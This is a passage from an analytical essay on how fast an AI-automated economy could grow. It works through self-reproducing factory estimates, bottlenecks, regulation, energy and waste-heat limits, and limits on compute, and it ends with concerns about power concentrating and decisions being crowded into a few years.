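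If 10.4 days were the only limit, the system could double in a week. But factories must make the film and the cables, and building factories takes energy too. An established plant spreads this energy over many years of output. In an economy growing at rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so it has produced little to set against the energy that went into it. For Binder's system, the growth rate must satisfy

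*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

with time in days. The 10.4 is the direct payback time, and the term with 154 is the additional energy that goes into factories, which rises with the growth rate. The solution is about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

The factories now limit growth more than the panels do. If the panels, cables and batteries took no energy but the factories stayed the same, the doubling time would fall only to just under nine days. Time spent building plants and processing materials raises the doubling time from 13 days to 16 if all the factories are in one place. The doubling time stays between ten days and a month for four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long power lines, even if transport adds a 12-day delay at every step in the supply chain.

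This is an upper limit, and a real economy would probably grow more slowly. Robots and computer chips have long supply chains that are much harder to analyse than smelting, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more than energy does. The panels need perovskite cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, five times present energy use, so panels beyond that point would need other materials. With substitutes for the perovskite or the catalyst, the economy might still double in weeks or a few months, much faster than the year or so that today's methods allow.

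### Tasks that machines can't do

Economists' main objection is that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors in which AI could in principle produce ideas without limit, but growth depends on whichever sectors are hardest to improve. Charles Jones calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti have shown that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every weak link.

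The effect of leaving some tasks to people is easy to calculate. Suppose people must still do a share *f* of all tasks, and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities. Workers who lose their old jobs move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this for the whole economy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same formula for AI research.

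| Share of tasks people must still do | Largest rise in output if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Largest rise if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Partial automation therefore allows a large but limited rise in output. A 20-fold rise would take a little over four years if output doubled every year, and about a century if it grew 3% a year. After that, growth would depend on how fast people automated the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, keeping growth at 30% a year would require the share of tasks not yet automated to shrink by about 12% each year.

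Binder accepts the 20-fold figure and argues that the last tasks would probably have been automated by the time the economy was 20 times as large. This is plausible for tasks that are difficult, but not for tasks that people want other people to do. Binder replies that those tasks, such as babysitting or singing, aren't needed to build factories. That is a good reply for physical output, but not for GDP. If people spent most of their income on services that only humans could provide, GDP could grow slowly while steel production doubled every year.

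A more serious possibility is that physical work is the bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that movement is often harder for machines than reasoning. It shows that if growth depends on at least one physical task that cannot be automated, people will keep some essential jobs however much computing power exists. This follows from the definition of such a task, so the disagreement is over whether one exists.

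Binder thinks hardware isn't the main obstacle to automating physical work. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split-hook hands, so machines can already do much skilled physical work when a person controls them. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would have the skills to control them itself. The record of remote control supports the claim about hardware, but it doesn't show that an AI system could run a mine or a chip factory without help. Binder also says current systems are not close to doing all the work people do.

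The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far smaller effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* quotes his 2025 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, or by less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for machines to learn. Binder objects that this kind of estimate assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low even for partial automation. But he and Binder are mostly answering different questions, since Acemoglu estimates the effect of automating a small share of tasks and Binder assumes that machines can do all of them.

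### Slow institutions and limited demand

Machines might become able to do all the work long before people let them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations. AI might design new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also say AI has advanced fast on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

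Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. On this view, how long a technology takes to adopt can matter more than how long it takes to invent.

A formula in *The AI Industrial Explosion* helps to show how much delay would matter. Suppose machines could reproduce themselves at a rate *a* if each started work at once, but there is a delay of τ years between producing a machine and using it. The growth rate then satisfies

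*g* = *a* × e^(−*g*τ)

If *a* is 1 a year, a three-month delay gives a doubling time of about ten months. A two-year delay raises it to 1.6 years, and a five-year delay to 2.6 years, which is still growth of 30% a year. Slow approvals for each new factory would therefore reduce growth much less than one might expect. Binder's fastest scenarios unrealistically assume that approvals take no time, but his general conclusion still holds with much longer delays.

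A ban on automated factories would be different, because it would keep *a* itself low. Binder doubts that bans would last, since a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours and could make far more weapons. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s until Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. They expect control of AI to resemble control of nuclear weapons, which has slowed the spread of those weapons without stopping it.

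The nuclear comparison can also support the other side. Only a few countries have nuclear weapons, and the factories, mines and power lines of an industrial explosion would be far easier to see than a smuggled blueprint. But far more governments and companies would profit from automated factories than from a bomb, so it is hard to say whether restraint would hold.

Another objection is that nobody would want so much output. People who consume more also leave less to reinvest, but Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. The Ramsey equation gives a similar result. With construction delays, Binder's economy earns about 59% a year on new capital. If people have no pure time preference and γ is 1.5, the best plan is for consumption to grow at a rate of 0.59/1.5, which doubles it every 21 months.

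Demand probably wouldn't run out early on. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, demand could come from governments competing with rivals, or from people who wanted to settle space, which would take enormous amounts of equipment. If nobody wanted more factories, growth would slow to well below the physical maximum.

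### Possible or likely

A reader who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This fairly describes the input-output calculations, which start from an economy that has already automated all its labour and so provide no evidence about whether or when that will happen. They are good evidence against the claim that factories and mines could not expand that fast.

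Estimates of likelihood depend much more on judgement. In the survey Davidson examined, every economist thought there was a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers showed them growth rates for the twentieth century and did not mention AI. Davidson called explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain" and thought stagnation was plausible too, since falling birth rates will mean fewer researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

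## 2025 and 2026: reaching the limits within decades

An economy whose machines could build more machines would reach the physical limits far sooner than today's economy would. If energy use grew at 2% a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,550 years; if it doubled every year, it would do so in 44. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 estimate how soon this could happen. Some of their dates are too early, but correcting them adds only a few decades if growth is that fast.

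### Growth at 15% a year

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time to reach each limit as *t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* is the natural logarithm of how many times larger energy use can become and *r* is its annual growth rate. They put *k* at about 10 for the waste heat that would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C and at 30.6 for the Sun's output. They set *r* at 15%, the rate at which they say AI's electricity use has grown over the past five years. At that rate, energy use would reach the heat limit in 67 years and the Sun's output in about 200. The speed of light would stop exponential growth after 237 years, so other stars would add only about 33 years.

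The effects of two assumptions in the calculation nearly cancel out. Their heat limit ignores the greenhouse effect, and Murphy's equation, which includes it, gives a *k* of 9.5. They also treat 15% as a continuously compounded rate. If energy use instead rises by 15% from one year to the next, each wait is 7% longer.

The starting point matters more, because the formula begins with all the energy people use, 633 exajoules a year, and assumes all of it grows at AI's rate. But Nachtrieb and Smith themselves put AI's share at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of the world's energy. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (1.75 exajoules) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), or about 1/360 of all energy use. At 15% a year, their energy use would take 39 years to grow 360-fold, so it would reach the heat limit in about 106 years and the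 Sun's output in about 243.

Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and everything else by 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100, and the deuterium in the oceans runs out around 2200. The simulation doesn't slow growth when the planet overheats. By the time the deuterium ran out, people would be burning 15% of the original stock every year, enough to heat the Earth's surface to about 7,000 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Growth would therefore have to stop long before then.

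### What data centres are doing now

For data centres alone, electricity use is projected to grow by about 15% a year over the next few years. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 14% a year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer 2030 figure of roughly 1,000, or nearly 16% a year. Electricity use by data centres built for AI is growing faster. It rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

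Total energy use is growing about a tenth as fast. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 3.6% a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) puts this at no less than 2.5 times the growth of total energy demand, so total energy demand must be growing by no more than about 1.4% a year. If data centres kept growing by 15% a year and everything else by 1.4%, data centres would use half the world's energy in the early 2070s, and only then would total energy use grow at anything like AI's rate.

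Growth could slow well before that. Nachtrieb and Smith mention rising electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of new training text as possible reasons. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and total use has kept rising.

AI could also raise energy use by making the whole economy grow faster. The IEA estimates this would add only 1 to 4% to world energy demand by 2035, because it expects most of the extra growth to come from rich countries' knowledge-intensive services, which need little energy per dollar of output. This estimate assumes AI raises productivity task by task. An economy of self-reproducing factories would use far more energy.

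### Growth at 35%, and a 6.5-year countdown

Naudé calculates that if an artificial superintelligence raised GDP growth to 35% a year, waste heat would be enough to boil the oceans about 26 years after the superintelligence was invented. For that to happen, energy use would have to grow about 12,200-fold, and *k*, the natural logarithm of that factor, is 9.41. Naudé multiplies 35% by 0.9, the correlation between energy use and GDP, to get energy growth of 31.5%, but then divides *k* by 35% instead of 31.5%. Using 31.5% gives 30 years, the figure in Naudé's introduction.

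Even 30 years is probably too short. A correlation of 0.9 means that two quantities move closely together, but it doesn't measure how much one rises when the other rises by 1%. Hein and Rudelle's historical relationship implies that energy use rises by about 0.68% for each 1% rise in GDP. On that basis, GDP growth of 35% a year would reach the limit in about 40 years.

The oceans would also take time to heat up. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that warming the climate system by 1 °C takes 4.8 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the upper ocean. After Naudé's 30 years, people would have released enough waste heat to raise the temperature by 46 °C if none of it escaped. The water would reach boiling point some years later. The delay would help little, because Naudé notes that people die after about six hours in air too hot and humid for their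 bodies to lose heat.

Zhu and Zhu themselves give a far shorter countdown of 6.5 years until the Earth has warmed by 1.5 °C, but it has little to do with AI. They estimate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before then, and that it now gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Nearly all of that gain is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Human energy use equals about 3% of the gain, and data centres account for less than one part in 10,000 of it.

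They suggest that unchecked AI growth could shorten the countdown from 6.5 years to four or five. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to average 10 to 20 times humanity's current energy use over those years. The 6.5-year figure is a forecast about climate change, which AI's waste heat would barely alter.

### How far AI itself can improve

Naudé argues that efficiency gains can't offset growth in computing indefinitely, because Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. If the number of operations computers perform doubles every two years, energy use must eventually rise too. But today's chips are far from that limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips could perform about three million times as many operations per joule before reaching it. Operations could then double every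 two years for 43 years without any increase in energy use.

They measure progress by "effective compute", the amount of computing that earlier software and chips would need to get the same result. It rises when people write better software or build more or better chips.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹²- to 10¹³-fold |
| Better chips | 10⁶-fold |
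| More chips, powered from Earth | 10⁵-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹-fold |

The software figure is the least certain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. The researchers guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ to train, which suggested a gap of at least 10⁵. They then multiplied this by between 10⁴ and 10¹², because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The midpoint of the resulting range is 10¹³.

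The chip figure has a firmer basis. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and each low-precision operation erases about ten bits, so the maximum is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present kinds of chip can improve only 200-fold. Reaching the maximum would require new kinds, and reversible computers might exceed it.

The estimate for more chips on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and that solar power on Earth can supply 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now. That would be 60,000 terawatts, over eight times what Murphy thought panels could produce if they covered all land. Correcting this lowers the estimate by only about a factor of ten.

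Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use a factor of 10¹² for software and get a total increase in effective compute of 10²³-fold on Earth and 10³²-fold with the Sun's whole output. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace it would reach those totals in 23 and 32 years. They think it could conceivably double every day or so once AI did the research and robots built the chip factories. They also warn that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit.

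Of the 10²³-fold growth available on Earth, a factor of 10¹⁸ comes from better software and chips, which need no more energy. AI could therefore improve by that factor without heating the planet more. The heat limit applies to how much AI people run and how many factories it operates.

### An economy that doubles every year

Factories and power stations have no such room for improvement, so the dates for an industrial explosion depend on how fast energy use can grow. The table shows when energy use, starting from today's 20 terawatts, would reach the limits from earlier sections at four growth rates.

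| Limit | 2% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3 °C | 287 years | 41 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 479 years | 68 years | 36 years | 14 years |
| Energy use equals the Sun's output | 1,550 years | 219 years | 117 years | 44 years |
| Radius at which the speed of light ends exponential growth | 150 light years | 21 light years | 11 light years | 4 light years |

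The two heat rows assume that people don't use sunlight and that all the growth happens on Earth. They give the time until energy use is high enough to cause the warming. The warming itself would take some years more.

If energy use doubles every year, the Sun is effectively the last source of energy that can keep growth going. The nearest star is a faint red dwarf 4.2 light years away. Even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take more than four years to reach it, and by then the economy would need 18 times as much energy as when the ship left.

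Karnofsky calculated that an economy doubling every year would reach its limit in about 250 years. He counted every atom in the galaxy, but nobody could reach most of them in that time. After the 44th doubling, growth would have to come from getting more value out of each joule.

Reaching the limit in 44 years would require much lighter collectors than Dyson's, because taking Jupiter apart to build his would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. An economy that doubled every year would have used only about a year and a half of the Sun's output by the time it reached the limit. If the collectors were as light as Binder's plastic solar film, enough of them to surround the Sun at the Earth's distance would weigh about 40% as much as the Moon. So there is enough material, but nobody has built a self-reproducing factory in space, and Binder's estimates of how fast factories can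 multiply are for the Earth.

### Stop or leave

On Earth, an economy that doubled every year would have about a decade before waste heat became dangerous. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the growth of knowledge, describes heat as a barrier that carbon-free energy can only postpone. Keeping the Earth habitable would then require stopping growth or moving energy-intensive production into space.

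Computing is well suited to moving off Earth, because its product is information, which weighs nothing and brings almost no heat back. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that one reason it gave was the move towards using the Sun's whole output. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, and so has a commercial interest in this solution.

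Zhu and Zhu think orbital data centres can't grow large enough to help, because a vacuum carries heat away poorly and launches cost too much. The heat objection is weaker than it sounds. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, while 20%-efficient solar panels generate about 270, so a data centre in orbit would need less radiator area than panel area. Launch costs are a stronger objection until factories in space can make most of the equipment.

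The timing would be difficult too. Hein and Rudelle assumed growth of 1% a year, which gave their space economy 70 years to grow as large as the Earth's. If the economy doubled every year, it would have only one year. People would therefore need to start building it before the heat became a problem, while they were still deciding whether to let growth continue.

### What more speed would be worth

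Doubling the growth rate halves the time left before reaching a limit, so each further doubling saves half as much time as the one before. If growth rose from 2% to 3% a year, energy use would match the Sun's output about 510 years sooner. If the doubling time were already one year, halving it would bring that date forward by 22 years.

If the plateau lasts a million years, then by Bostrom's formula, reaching it 510 years sooner is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points, and reaching it 22 years sooner is worth 0.002 percentage points. Even moving from 2% growth to yearly doubling, which would bring the plateau 1,500 years sooner, is worth only 0.15 percentage points.

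Faster growth may matter more for safety. Suppose the state risk, the danger that comes from living with existing technology, is 0.1% a year and ends when humanity's energy use reaches the Sun's output. Humanity then has a 21% chance of getting there at 2% growth, 35% at 3% and 96% if the economy doubles every year. On these assumptions, the first big acceleration is very valuable, but halving the doubling time again would add only two percentage points because little danger would be left to avoid.

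This calculation leaves out the step risk of building the new technology. In the simple model where that risk rises with the square of the growth rate, growth is safest when the yearly step risk equals the yearly state risk. With a state risk of 0.1%, yearly doubling would be the safest rate only if the step risk at 2% growth were below one in a million a year. Few people who worry about advanced AI would put it that low. The model may exaggerate how quickly danger rises with speed, but once an economy is doubling every year, there is much less to gain from faster growth and less time to notice mistakes.

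### Decisions crowded into a few years

Karnofsky expects such growth to change everything faster than people could process, perhaps with AI systems producing output that nobody could really understand. He compares the world to a plane speeding down a runway while the passengers discuss how to fasten their seat belts comfortably. If the economy doubled every year, within eight years it could be large enough to warm the Earth by 3 °C.

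Small differences in timing would also matter more. If two powers started with equal output and one doubled its output every year while the other took two years, the faster one would be twice as large after two years. At 3% and 2% growth, that takes 70 years. A country with a quarter of world output that doubled every year while everyone else took two years would be larger than the rest of the world combined after a little over three years. The Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether one country could become dominant this way, and whether having twice a rival's GDP might be worth a 30-year technological lead.

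Who gained power would depend on which kind of progress came first. Davidson and colleagues think that if better software alone made AI improve explosively, power could end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup. If progress also needed new chip factories, mines and power stations, power would spread more widely. But countries with strong industry and permissive rules would have an advantage, and the researchers think authoritarian governments might be better placed to expand quickly.

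MacAskill's argument about lasting changes becomes more urgent in this case. If AI can make a constitution or a division of space resources permanent, people might have to choose one within a few decades, whereas a slower economy would give them centuries to experiment. Davidson and colleagues also describe a gradual path that would leave more time, with progress starting at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeding up later.

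Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the premise because they expect organisations to adopt AI much more slowly than AI improves. The IEA's evidence supports their view for the next few years. The agency reports slow grid connections, growing local opposition to data centres, and shortages of memory chips that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

Slow adoption would change the dates much more if it prevented fast growth than if it only postponed it. If yearly doubling began in 2075 instead of 2030, every limit would come 45 years later. If bottlenecks kept growth in energy use to 5% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in about 190 years, and energy use would match the Sun's output in about 630 years. People usually overcome obstacles such as shortages of chips and grid connections. The limits would stay centuries away only if something held growth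 down permanently, such as essential work that machines never learned to do or a ban on automated factories that every major country kept.
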